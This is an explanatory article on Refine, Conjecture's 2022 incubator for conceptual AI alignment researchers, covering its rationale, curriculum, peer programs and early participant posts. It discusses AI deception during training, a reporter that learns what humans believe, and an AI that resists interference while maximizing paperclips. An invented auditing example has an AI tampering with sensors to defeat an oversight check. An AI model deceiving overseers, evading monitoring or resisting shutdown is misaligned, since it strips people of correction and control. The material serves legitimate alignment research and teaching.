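# Refine, Conjecture's 2022 incubator for conceptual alignment researchers

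## Conceptual alignment research and the routes into it in 2022

Refine was a three-month training program for AI alignment researchers, which Adam Shimi ran at the London company Conjecture from August to October 2022. He wanted it to produce people with their own research agendas, radically different from those of established researchers. Five people took part. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the cohort 0 out of 5 on that aim and said he did not plan to run another cohort.

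### Alignment by experiment and by argument

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially when the systems are very capable. Designers train a modern AI system by rewarding behavior that looks right on a set of examples, rather than writing in its goal line by line, and more than one goal can fit the same examples. In an experiment from David Krueger's lab at the University of Cambridge, researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, and when the researchers later put it elsewhere, the agent went to the top right corner anyway. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an August 2022 survey of the field by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, discusses the result. Larsen, who wrote most of the survey, thought it was very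 good to see such a failure happen in a real system. But he felt he had not learned much from it, because training always leaves many things unvaried, and whatever goal the agent picks up will turn out wrong when one of them changes.

Conceptual alignment researchers study what the alignment problem is and what could solve it, mainly through argument and simple mathematics rather than experiments on models. One example is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group of three researchers including Paul Christiano, was trying to solve in 2022. Suppose an AI system predicts what will happen in the world and acts on its predictions. Its operators want a second model, the reporter, to tell them what the first one believes. The obvious way to train the reporter is to grade its answers against human answers. But suppose a thief has tampered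 with a camera so that an empty vault looks full. The first system has detected that the vault is empty, but the people watching the feed say it is full, so a reporter that answers "full" is graded as correct. This grading rewards a model of what humans think is true, which is likely to be easier to learn than a model of what the AI system believes, because a human is simpler than the AI system.

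That argument relied on no experiments. ARC contributed a question precise enough that other people could propose a training method and then look for a case in which it fails. Larsen counted ELK among the most promising approaches to alignment, but in the same entry he doubted that a solution exists even in theory.

Few people did this sort of work. Larsen and Lifland put three names in their "mostly conceptual" column: ARC, the independent researcher John Wentworth, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on goals and agency. They put OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, Ought, Encultured and Refine's future host, Conjecture, in the "mostly applied" column. Their rough headcounts total about 16 people in the first column and more than 100 in the second, though some of the larger figures cover all staff and the table leaves out most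 independent researchers.

### A field without a paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they do not yet agree on its basic questions, concepts and standards of success. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Wentworth's 2021 guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and addressed rival schools as much as nature. Wentworth thought this described alignment closely. Alignment researchers have to spend a lot of effort explaining why they chose their problems and tools, because their readers are used to different ones.

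*Understanding AI alignment research*, a systematic analysis from June 2022, reports that the alignment literature grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022. Covering the subject required 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, 582 wiki entries and 420 items from a newsletter that summarizes articles, as well as papers and books. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a public forum, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for alignment research.

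Researchers in such a field organize their work around research agendas, connected sets of questions and methods that one researcher or group pursues over years. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth recalled privately estimating the year before that his agenda would take about eight years, three for the core theory and five for getting from theory to practice.

Shimi named Wentworth, Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Steve Byrnes when he described the kind of researcher Refine should create. The descriptions of their work below are mostly based on summaries by Larsen and Lifland, who warned that the researchers had not endorsed them.

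Wentworth wanted to clarify what an agent is. He looked for properties that evolution, markets and machine-learning training all tend to select for. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he discussed agency in *E. coli* and financial markets. One of his main conjectures is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a wide variety of minds will settle on similar high-level categories, such as "tree" or "person". If it holds, people might be able to refer an AI system to the category "person" without first defining it exactly.

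Christiano was working on ELK. Kosoy was building infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents. An AI cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it, because the model would have to include the AI's entire mind. Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses imprecise probability, which lets an agent be definite about some parts of the world and vague about the rest. Kosoy had also derived an alignment proposal from the theory, in which the AI would identify the agents that existed before it did, discard those too powerful or too unlike humans, infer what the rest want, and pursue a combination of their goals.

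Hubinger, at MIRI, worked on deception, the possibility that a system behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. He planned to find a property that rules out deception and to check for it at every stage of training. One candidate was myopia, meaning that a system cares only about the present step and so has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone to benefit at a later step. Byrnes, an independent researcher, asked how to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) whose learning algorithms resemble the human brain's, and much of his work was neuroscience.

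These five agendas have almost no technique in common.

### Ways into the field

A newcomer in 2022 usually began with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that taught existing ideas and did not aim to produce research. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi thought the course strongly reflected the outlook of one researcher, Richard Ngo. Other programs used it as a baseline. The organizers of SERI MATS, for example, wanted applicants who knew the field about as well as someone who had finished the course.

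SERI MATS, later renamed MATS, was the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It followed the apprenticeship model (Shimi also calls it the accelerated PhD model), in which a newcomer works under an established researcher on that researcher's agenda. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) announced the second round, which had three stages. Participants read and discussed one agenda for four weeks, at about ten hours a week, then spent two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. Those who did well went to Berkeley for eight weeks of full research, from late July to mid-September. The program paid $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 at the end, and covered expenses. Hubinger and Wentworth were among the six mentors.

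The organizers too called the field pre-paradigmatic, and concluded that they should support many agendas at once so that the agendas would not all fail together. They thought that working one-to-one with a mentor was the fastest way to learn alignment theory, and that mentors' time was their scarcest resource. So each mentor wrote the selection questions for their own applicants, and the organizers preferred to reject a strong candidate rather than admit a weak one. They intended scholars to become capable of original agendas eventually, but for the first few months they were "generally more excited about mentees working on an established mentor's research agenda".

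The program was growing quickly. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended three grants for it totaling $195,000. By the autumn, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) listed 17 mentors. Kosoy had joined Wentworth and Hubinger, so three of the five people Shimi held up as models were now mentors. Larsen wrote most of his survey that summer as a scholar under Wentworth, so the program clearly allowed work outside a mentor's agenda, though perhaps not a new agenda.

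AI Safety Camp was older and less intensive. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report describes its purpose as letting selected applicants test their fit for AI safety research, and the fund gave it $85,000 for a virtual and a physical camp. Shimi, who was involved in the latest edition, said that it too had become a form of apprenticeship. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) offered fellowships to people from other disciplines. Shimi thought well of it, but said it aimed at diversity and not necessarily at producing conceptual alignment researchers or new approaches. His argument for Refine was that none of these programs was designed to help people start their own research agendas.

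One route was to work alone on grants. Wentworth recommended it warmly, for the same reason the SERI organizers gave for apprenticeships. He argued that nobody had yet found the right way to frame the problem, so the field needed people who had not committed themselves to its senior members' strategies. He reported earning about $90,000 a year and said his grant applications took a day to write. The main funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Applicants needed a proposal or public writing that showed a real grasp of the alignment problem, or a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing.

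Funding was not the main obstacle, at least for people with a clear plan. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the LTFF's account of the sixteen months from January 2022, reports 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out across all the fund's areas. The fund accepted 37.4 percent of all applications and half of those that passed a first screening. It also paid people to study. *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* is by a software engineer who had worked in industry for 3.5 years and whose machine learning background was half of an online course.

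Solo researchers lacked company. Wentworth wrote that experienced researchers ignored most posts that did not look promising to them, but would often respond to someone who asked directly. He had received his own first grant about a year after quitting a data science job. He also passed on Shimi's warning that most people who set out in a direction nobody has tried end up going in the most obvious one, which everybody has tried. Wentworth's remedy was to bring knowledge that others in the field did not have, as he had done with systems biology and economics. Adam Gleave, one of the LTFF's managers, was more cautious about this route, saying in the fund's 2021 report that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation.

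### Shimi and Conjecture

Gleave made that remark while recommending Shimi for a grant, and the LTFF gave Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research. Shimi had finished a PhD in 2020 at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, on the theory of distributed computing (how separate machines coordinate). He had been working with Hubinger since mid-2020 and had written a number of posts for the Alignment Forum. Gleave particularly liked his literature review on goal-directedness (what it means for a system to have a goal) and thought it showed a talent for distillation, or making other people's research clear. He worried that the distributed-computing papers had only six citations. He considered it in Shimi's favor that he had research experience from the PhD, that Hubinger informally mentored him for about an hour a week, and that he wanted to join an organization in the long run,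 which the pandemic had made difficult.

The organization was Conjecture, which Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded and announced on 8 April 2022. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and released open language models, or had been independent researchers like Shimi. Its investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, Andrej Karpathy, Nat Friedman and the Collison brothers (Conjecture, 2022). The founders had chosen a for-profit company with products to sell because investment would let them grow quickly, and they kept complete control. They thought AGI might come soon and would probably develop from existing machine-learning methods.

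Conjecture began with three research directions. Two concerned large language models, with one seeking a new way of thinking about what these models are and the other seeking tools for understanding their inner workings. The third was the history and philosophy of alignment, which meant mapping the different approaches, translating between them and recovering ideas that people had dropped too early. Shimi's epistemology team took on this third direction, studying how to make progress on a problem that allows so little trial and error. Larsen said that he consistently learned from Shimi's posts, but he was unsure about stepping back to study how to do alignment research. He pointed out that such work is slow to produce results, which fits poorly with the company's expectation that it had little time.

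In April, Conjecture said it wanted to host independent conceptual researchers who had outside funding, with Shimi as their manager. It also wanted to run an incubator, which became Refine, where new conceptual researchers could "propose and grow their own research directions". The LTFF paid for Refine's first cohort, and Conjecture ran the incubator's operations.

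## Why Refine was set up and how it was meant to work

Shimi opened applications for Refine in April 2022 and published his full reasoning on 20 July, shortly before the first cohort started. The idea came mostly from his frustration with the slow growth of conceptual alignment research, and partly from a project with Jessica Cooper for an independent lab. He was also bothered that people outside the United States had nothing they could attend in person when he conceived of Refine, as he recalled in a comment on the post-mortem Conjecture published that November.

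The July plan published by Conjecture argued that the field needed far more people attacking alignment from far more angles. None of the existing approaches seemed likely to yield a full solution, and many important discoveries, especially on problems where evidence is hard to get, had come from many partial attempts rather than from one genius who saw through the details. According to the plan, conceptual researchers supply most of the new angles but are hard to find. Shimi blamed this on how newcomers learned the field, false beliefs about what the work requires, and a lack of feedback.

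### Productive mistakes

Shimi had already made the first two steps of this argument in April 2022, in Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal, then gave a doubt and a benefit for each of seven research programs. He disagreed with how ARC had stated the ELK problem and with every proposed solution, but he thought ELK had been useful because it pushed people to solve it or explain exactly why they couldn't. He doubted that anyone would build a brain-like AGI before one based on ordinary machine learning. Still, he credited Byrnes with a reliable way of applying results from neuroscience to alignment.

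A productive mistake is a proposal that fails as a solution but reveals something later work can build on. Shimi took the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's last theorem by proving a conjecture the two men had formulated. Shimi also cites Copernicus, whose sun-centered model at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's.

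This view of progress also explains why Shimi wanted variety and not just cleverer researchers. He thought of research as uncovering hidden evidence about a problem. Any one approach uncovers less and less as people pursue it, so ten copies of the best alignment researcher would be worth less than ten people who look in different places. He argued that Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Poincaré and others who had tried to unify mechanics and electromagnetism, but succeeded because he was good at seeing what the known physics already implied. Better mathematicians then developed his theory.

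Readers of the post mostly agreed, but one thought that variety should come about by itself when many people think carefully, and that pushing for it directly could produce "a lot of wacky approaches" from people who had given up careful thinking too early. The reader added that many great ideas looked like garbage at first, as did many bad ones, and asked whether anyone could have told them apart at the time. Another objection was that the historical cases differ from alignment, because a scientist's odd idea counts as a success if it turns out to be useful for anything, while alignment researchers need ideas that solve one particular problem.

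That last objection seems right to me about the historical examples, since Shimi picked them by looking back from successes. His partial answer was that the researchers behind the seven programs he praised all understood the same basic difficulties, though the programs differ a great deal. If that understanding made their mistakes productive, a newcomer has to learn those difficulties before variety helps much.

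### Why Shimi expected the problem to be hard

Shimi described the difficulties in June, in Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. Epistemological vigilance means stating and questioning the assumptions behind a theory or an experiment. Three French sociologists, Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, had borrowed the term from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing, and gave reasons to doubt each one in alignment:

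- Boundedness, that the forces involved have limits one can estimate. The designer of a bridge knows roughly how much load it will carry, but nobody has a useful limit on how strongly a future AI system could act on the world.
- Direct access, that researchers can experiment on the thing they study. The systems that alignment researchers worry about most did not exist.
- Iteration, that it is safe to fail and try again. The Apollo engineers tested their hardware until it stopped breaking, whereas the first serious failure of a very powerful AI system might be the last.
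- Relaxed ergodicity, that averaging over what a system could do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. A system that pursues a goal strongly makes improbable outcomes probable.
- Closedness, that one can study the system apart from the rest of the world. Attackers in computer security can exploit a chip's power consumption, which the formal description of the system leaves out, and a capable AI system could exploit similar gaps.
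- Newtonian behavior, that a system responds to a push in a predictable way. Cancer cells can adapt when a treatment blocks only some of their signaling pathways. An AI system might likewise find another route to the same result.

Each of these assumptions fails in some other field. Shimi thought alignment was unusual because all six were in doubt at once and their failures made each other worse. For example, a researcher without direct access to a system could normally wait until it exists, but waiting is dangerous if the first attempt has to succeed.

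He asked other researchers only to consider the assumptions, and welcomed arguments that one of them holds. In an appendix, Conjecture wrote that it expected all six to fail by default.

### The example of water

The July plan gives no historical case in the main text. In a footnote, Shimi cited Adrian Currie's *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* and the chapters on electrolysis and on chemical atomism in *Is Water H2O?*, a 2012 book by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang.

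Experimenters first used electrolysis, the splitting of a substance with an electric current, on water in 1800. Hydrogen and oxygen came off at separate electrodes. Getting both gases looks like proof that water is a compound of the two, but Chang asks in his chapter *Electrolysis* how the pieces could come out so far apart if the current was breaking each particle of water in two. Humphry Davy tried putting the water in two gold cups joined only by a damp bridge of asbestos, and, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Is Water H₂O? (2)*, the products still appeared at distant sites. Johann Wilhelm Ritter thought hydrogen was water combined with negative electricity and oxygen was water combined with positive electricity, which would mean that each gas formed where it appeared. Most chemists still decided that water was a compound, but the separation of the gases troubled them until the ionic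 theory.

Chemists then had to find the formula. Water contains about eight parts of oxygen to one of hydrogen by weight. An oxygen atom therefore weighs about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if a particle of water has one of each, or sixteen times as much if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Chemists could not tell which was right by weighing the ingredients. John Dalton chose HO in 1808. Amedeo Avogadro published H2O soon afterwards, but according to Chang's summary of a talk, *Is Water H20?*, most chemists at first rejected it. They did not generally agree on H2O until the 1860s.

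In the meantime, chemists worked with at least five systems of atomic chemistry, each with its own aims and its own ways of weighing, counting or sorting atoms. Chang thinks reliable methods of counting atoms settled the question, not the later revival of Avogadro's ideas. These methods used substitution reactions, which replace some of the atoms in a molecule with others. If a reaction can replace half the hydrogen in water and leave the other half, each particle of water must contain at least two hydrogen atoms.

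This example fits Shimi's general claim well. No single chemist worked out the composition of water, and chemists who were wrong about much of it contributed pieces of the answer. It supports Refine less well, because more than fifty years passed between Dalton's formula and the agreement on H2O, while Shimi thought alignment researchers might have 5 to 15 years. He admitted that fundamental science had historically been too slow, and hoped that studying what had held it back would show how to speed it up.

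The correct formula was also in print almost from the start. Chemists had enough proposals, but they had no good way to tell which one was right until laboratory methods gave them one. But Shimi himself listed among his assumptions that alignment researchers mostly cannot experiment on the thing they care about. Although he wrote in *Productive Mistakes* that experiments on current systems were also crucial, Refine was not meant to train people to do them.

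Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, summarizes Chang's broader conclusion as the view that science progresses better when a discipline maintains several "systems of practice" at once. That is a reason to keep developed traditions alive, but it takes a further argument to justify having newcomers start their own.

### One problem in many versions

Researchers who pursue very different approaches need something to keep them working on the same problem. Shimi proposed unbounded atomic optimization (UAO) for this in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), which came out nine days after the plan. Optimization here means pushing the physical world toward a chosen set of states. It takes more optimization to hit a smaller or more distant target, to be more certain of hitting it, or to keep the world there afterwards. "Unbounded" means the amount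 is finite but nobody knows the limit. "Atomic" means nobody can interrupt the process in practice. Shimi took that word from distributed computing, where no other process can observe an atomic operation half done.

One of his examples is an AI system whose task is to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current number. Ordinary factories could do that. But if the system must also make it as certain as possible that production reaches the target and never falls below it, it will keep working to secure the result after it has enough factories. The most secure option might be to rebuild the Earth for paperclip production and prevent people from interfering. A modest goal therefore gives little protection when nobody can limit the system's effort or stop it.

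This argument doesn't depend on how the AI system became so powerful. In one familiar scenario, it improves itself so fast that nobody can react. In others, nobody can stop it because that would take an agreement across the whole economy. Shimi was frustrated by people who dismissed the risk because they found one scenario implausible.

He also wanted to use UAO to generate research directions, and described three ways to do so. First, a researcher can specify the mechanism. Christiano assumed neural networks trained in the usual way, Byrnes assumed learning algorithms like the brain's, early researchers at MIRI assumed a hand-written program that could improve itself, and Andrew Critch looked at the economy as a whole. Second, a researcher can leave the mechanism open and study one possible remedy, as Wentworth did when he looked for exact definitions of what people value. Third, a researcher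 can start from a set of tools and state the problem in a form that suits those tools. The third way seems the most natural for someone coming from an unrelated discipline.

Shimi worried that filling in the details of the alignment problem might turn it into a much easier problem, or a different one altogether. He thought this happened when people translated alignment into standard machine learning and ended up working on systems whose power was safely limited.

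### The obstacles, and what mentors pass on

The first obstacle Shimi identified was "built-in ontological commitments", meaning assumptions about what the problem consists of. Almost every attempt to train conceptual researchers relied on mentors, and someone who has learned to see the problem in a mentor's terms finds it hard to explore a very different approach.

The second was a set of beliefs about entry requirements, which Shimi had heard from candidates and from people running programs. They thought a conceptual researcher had to know all the previous literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi disagreed with all three. He thought the literature was broad but not deep, so a few key ideas mattered more than complete coverage. A lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and people could learn the relevant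 machine learning as they went or work on approaches that needed little of it.

Finally, newcomers got no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum. Feedback came mainly from other researchers, and a beginner usually didn't know any. Without it, people lost motivation and could not tell whether their work had anything to do with the core problem.

In *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, Shimi (2022) gave another reason why early work got poor feedback. He called a set of works a mosaic if every piece fits a clear structure that the researcher had from the beginning, and a palimpsest if the researcher keeps rewriting earlier attempts without a clear plan. The second term comes from the manuscripts that medieval monks wrote over. Shimi adapted the distinction from the economist David Galenson, who contrasted painters who planned everything, such as Picasso, with those who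 worked by trial and error, such as Cézanne. Shimi's main example of a mosaic was the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. His main example of a palimpsest was Christiano's blog posts, which keep returning to the same few topics and correcting what Christiano said before.

He thought readers were biased toward mosaics because they look finished. When someone posts part of a palimpsest, readers criticize it for lacking a complete structure, and people learn not to publish such work. The labels are rather loose. Shimi first put Byrnes's work among the mosaics, but Byrnes commented on the Conjecture post that he had been writing and rewriting the same ideas for as long as he had worked on the subject. Shimi agreed and changed the label.

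The distinction mattered for Refine because trial-and-error thinkers tend to do their best work late in life, and Shimi did not think there was time for that. He listed how to speed such people up as an open problem, along with what mix of the two kinds of work to aim for with only a few researchers.

I think the obstacle about mentors is the weakest of the three. A mentor passes on skill as well as assumptions. An experienced researcher can often spot a hole in an argument, or recall that someone tried the same idea years ago and why it failed, and a student learns to do this by watching. Shimi granted that mentorship "comes with many benefits". The organizers of SERI MATS had chosen apprenticeship for its speed, and Hubinger had mentored Shimi. Shimi's warning that people who try a new direction usually end up in the most obvious one also counts in favor of mentors, because a newcomer has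 trouble avoiding the obvious direction without knowing which one it is.

Shimi could reply that much of what a mentor teaches is useful only within one agenda. Kosoy's students, for example, learn mathematics that Byrnes's students don't need. If so, a newcomer who wants to start a new agenda loses less by skipping the apprenticeship, and mainly needs to learn to criticize arguments, which someone without an agenda could teach. This reply is less convincing if a new agenda also requires deep technical or scientific knowledge, which all five of the researchers Shimi admired had developed. Nobody acquires that in three months, so participants would need to have it when they arrived.

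Neither side had data, and when a reader asked in November for statistics on how well such programs had done, Shimi did not know of any. My guess is that apprenticeship is safer for most people, because a good researcher can question a mentor's assumptions later, but a fresh perspective is of little use without research skill. But SERI MATS was already offering apprenticeships, so the field could learn more from a small trial of something else than from another apprenticeship program.

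### Choosing and teaching the participants

Shimi looked for applicants who were relentlessly resourceful, had access to "weird and different ideas and frames", and understood the alignment problem, in that order of priority.

The first comes from the investor Paul Graham, who used it for startup founders. Graham reasoned that the difficulties in any interesting field are new, so you don't know in advance how hard an obstacle will be. He concluded that you have to keep trying different things as well as persist. Shimi saw this trait in the five researchers he held up as models. In his view, they kept looking for answers to their questions and could work while confused without escaping into mathematics too early.

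He explained the second criterion with a story from the game designer Jesse Schell about a juggler whose tricks nobody else could copy. The juggler had taken one trick from a ballet, one from a flock of geese and one from a paper punch machine, and advised people to look for inspiration anywhere except in other jugglers.

Shimi ranked understanding of alignment last because he expected anyone who cared enough to apply to have the minimum understanding needed. He also thought prior experience could do harm by narrowing a person's sense of which ideas are reasonable.

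Some readers of the April call doubted that he would find the right people. One thought the necessary intelligence and drive are rare and mostly settled early in life, and that people who have them are usually busy with profitable careers by the time they graduate. Another recalled research suggesting that people transfer skills to a new field only when they have mastered the old one. If so, the second criterion should have included expertise in another subject, not only unusual ideas.

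Shimi reviewed applications as they came in and gave applicants a work task before deciding. He chose five people, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were deeply involved in the alignment field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it.

Before the program started, participants were to read and discuss five posts that took very different views of the alignment problem. Critch wrote about disasters that arise from many AI systems interacting, with no single one in charge. Wentworth explained why one might study the foundations of agency. Hubinger asked how anyone could become confident that a machine-learning system is safe, and Christiano described his research method. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behavior does not.

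Two weeks of reading, presentations and debates would follow. The first week was on the history and philosophy of science and covered productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance, mosaics and palimpsests, and pluralism. The second was on alignment itself and covered UAO and a map of conceptual research. Shimi said he wanted to bias the participants toward the core questions while leaving them plenty of room.

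Nearly all of this was Shimi's own thinking. UAO is more general than any one agenda, but it assumes that the danger comes from something pursuing a goal with great force. Shimi was therefore replacing a mentor's commitments with a smaller set of his own. He probably had to, since participants with no shared idea of the problem could easily have worked on something else. But this meant that Refine could only reduce the first obstacle, not remove it.

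### The ten-week loop

The remaining ten weeks consisted of repeated rounds. A participant came up with an idea and explored it. The participant and Shimi then discussed what the idea assumed, which parts were interesting even if it was a mistake, and where it failed, and declared it open or closed. They closed it if it was irrelevant, if it wasn't a priority, or if they saw no clear way to improve or extend it. After closing an idea, the participant wrote something about it and started on a new direction. If the idea stayed open, the next round began from the questions that the discussion had raised.

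As an invented example, suppose one participant used to be an auditor. She proposes that an AI system running a company's warehouses should record everything it does in a ledger, while a separate system keeps a second ledger from cameras and other sensors. If the ledgers don't match, the company would shut the AI system down.

In the discussion, she and Shimi find that the idea assumes that the company can shut the system down in time, that everything important shows up in one of the ledgers, and that the AI system will not change its behavior because of the audit. The check requires the two records to be independent, but it doesn't require the auditor to be smarter than the AI system. If each ledger has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a false entry and the errors are independent, both will miss it 1 time in 100. But an AI system that can tamper with the sensors can make the second ledger wrong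 whenever the first one is, in which case the second ledger adds nothing. They keep the idea open because they now have a better question, which is how any record can stay independent of a system that can act on everything around it.

In the next round she suggests relying on records from before the company turned the AI system on. These could expose some lies about the past, at least if the system cannot reach every copy. But they contain nothing about what happens later, and neither she nor Shimi can see how to extend the idea. They stop working on the question, and she writes a post describing it and the two failed answers before moving on to something else. If another researcher later finds a use for the question, the auditing idea will have been a productive mistake.

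An experienced alignment researcher would have recognized the problem with the sensors at once, because it is the same problem as the tampered vault camera in ELK. Working it out herself might have taught the auditor more than reading about it, but it would have used up part of her ten weeks. The loop has no experiment or proof to settle whether an idea stays open, so a lot depends on the mentor's knowledge and judgment.

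### The generalist mentor

Shimi was Refine's generalist mentor, by which he meant someone who can see value and problems in almost any approach and understands alignment well enough to give relevant feedback, but does not supervise work on an agenda of their own. He hoped this would give participants the feedback that independent newcomers lacked, without the assumptions they would absorb in an apprenticeship. He also hoped it would save the time of established researchers, who were scarce.

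Shimi thought the mentor role suited researchers like those on his epistemology team, who know many approaches without being invested in one. But someone with a broad view may not be able to check a technical argument in detail, and the more original a participant's idea is, the less likely the mentor is to know the relevant field. Shimi was the cohort's only mentor, so a participant whose ideas he misjudged had no other mentor in the program to turn to, although Conjecture's researchers would be in the same offices for part of it.

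Participants received about $3,000 a month after tax for meals and personal spending, plus travel and housing. The monthly pay came to about $9,000 for the whole program, compared with $22,000 for a SERI MATS scholar who completed all three stages. Participants had no obligations to Conjecture in return, such as working on its agendas or collaborating with it afterwards. Shimi did not want them to work on his research ideas either.

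### From the April call to the July plan

The call for applicants set aside the first month for discussing models of alignment and existing approaches, and about two months for participants' own ideas. Between April and July, Shimi cut the teaching to two weeks, half of which was history and philosophy of science. Participants would have more time to write and get feedback, but only about a week of scheduled teaching on alignment itself, apart from the reading group. That was probably fine for people who had thought about the problem for years, but it left less instruction for anyone admitted mainly for their unusual ideas.

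Applicants had expected to spend the whole program in London, but for administrative reasons it would now start in France and move to Conjecture's London offices later. Starting in France allowed everyone to be together in person from the beginning.

In April, the aim was for each participant to settle on one research bet (an idea promising enough to try for a few months) that deserved funding and could fill the following six months. The July plan included a final write-up and help with applying for grants or finding a job, at Conjecture or elsewhere. Shimi told applicants in April that he anticipated further cohorts. In July he called Refine an experiment, which Conjecture would try to repeat and enlarge if it produced exciting research and researchers.

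The July plan also named five outside judges: Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar, another alignment researcher. Each had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether they found it exciting. Shimi did not say how many favorable opinions would count as success. He worried about the effect of constant evaluation on people doing uncertain work, and quoted the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb on the humiliation of having nothing to show for years. So he planned to judge participants when he selected them and again in the post-mortem, and to focus only on helping them while the program ran.

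Four of the five judges were among the researchers Shimi had held up as models in April. They were well qualified, but they were an awkward choice for a program that wanted ideas radically different from theirs, because if assumptions shape what researchers can see, they also shape which ideas judges find exciting. Wentworth had given Shimi some reason to worry less. After a conversation with Hubinger, Wentworth said that the two of them would rank good proposals very differently but would mostly agree on which ones had any hope at all.

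## What the five participants produced, August to October 2022

The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Shimi had summarized the cohort's experience in July without saying which participant had which experience, but Chin and Bricman described their backgrounds in their posts. Chin had worked as a non-software engineer in oil and gas and had first properly encountered alignment a year or two earlier. Bricman had a background in machine learning and, as an undergraduate, had looked briefly into other approaches to learning and reasoning, such as expert systems.

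### The blog post days

Shimi set three blog post days, 12 August, 19 August and 16 September, to get participants to write something up and publish it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

The first blog post day came at the end of the teaching week on research method. The July plan put the week on alignment next, but the second blog post day came only a week after the first. In *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, Shimi described that week as the participants' first week of research on their own ideas. The teaching on alignment probably took place alongside that research, or before the week on method.

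Fewer people posted on the second blog post day. Shimi thought it had still gone well, because those who hadn't finished a post had done interesting research while trying to write one, or had read things that excited them. For the third, he announced the deadline on a Monday and participants spread the work over the week. In *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022), he said he was mostly pushing them to generate and revise ideas, and cared less at that stage about whether outsiders could follow the results. The posts were mainly a way to get feedback, and he planned to work much more on clarity in October.

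Participants also published between these days and after the last one. Going by the lists of Refine posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, Bricman wrote nine posts and Chin seven, more than the other three participants combined.

### Chin's misunderstanding of the problem

On the first blog post day, Chin admitted that he had missed the point of the alignment problem until he joined Refine. He had read three of the standard popular books (*Superintelligence*, *The Alignment Problem* and *Human Compatible*), watched all of Rob Miles's videos on AI safety and taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. He had learned that a very capable AI system would "Goodhart" any goal people gave it, pushing so hard on a measure of success that the measure no longer matched what they wanted. But he couldn't see why this would kill everyone. Such a system could do so many different things that he thought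 it would take extremely bad luck for it to end up killing all of humanity.

He attributed this partly to his old job as a safety engineer in oil and gas. Engineers in that field identify specific failures, estimate their probability and limit the damage, so he kept looking for a specific failure he could picture. He had also been thinking of a superintelligent AI as a very powerful tool, and aligning a tool with human values made little sense to him because Hitler's values were also human values.

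Chin changed his mind when he imagined the AI as a person with immense power, against the usual advice not to anthropomorphize. In training, this agent learns to recognize humans and behave toward them in a certain way, without understanding what a human is. Some time after deployment, humans get in the way of its goals, and it removes them like any other obstacle. In this scenario, human extinction no longer requires a coincidence. Chin now thought the hard part was to give an AI an understanding of the world similar to ours, in which humans have real thoughts and emotions, and he hoped that such an AI would care about not destroying them. He was still highly uncertain that he had found the crux of the problem.

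One reader saw no point in Chin's search for the correct goal. The reader argued that any goal people give an AI is only a proxy for what they value, and that strongly maximizing a proxy is catastrophic however well they chose it. Another reader agreed that this applied to fixed goals but suggested giving the AI a rule for finding its goal. The rule, F, takes the current state of the world, including what people value, and returns a function U that scores possible futures. The AI doesn't know the exact state of the world, so it chooses the action with the highest expected score over all the states it considers possible.

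As an invented example, suppose the AI assigns a 60 percent chance to a town wanting a dam. Building the dam scores 1 if the town wants it and −10 if it doesn't. If the AI builds without asking, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4. If it asks the residents first, which subtracts 0.1, and builds only if they say yes, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it asks. It also gains nothing by persuading the town to like dams, because F refers to what people valued when the AI made its decision.

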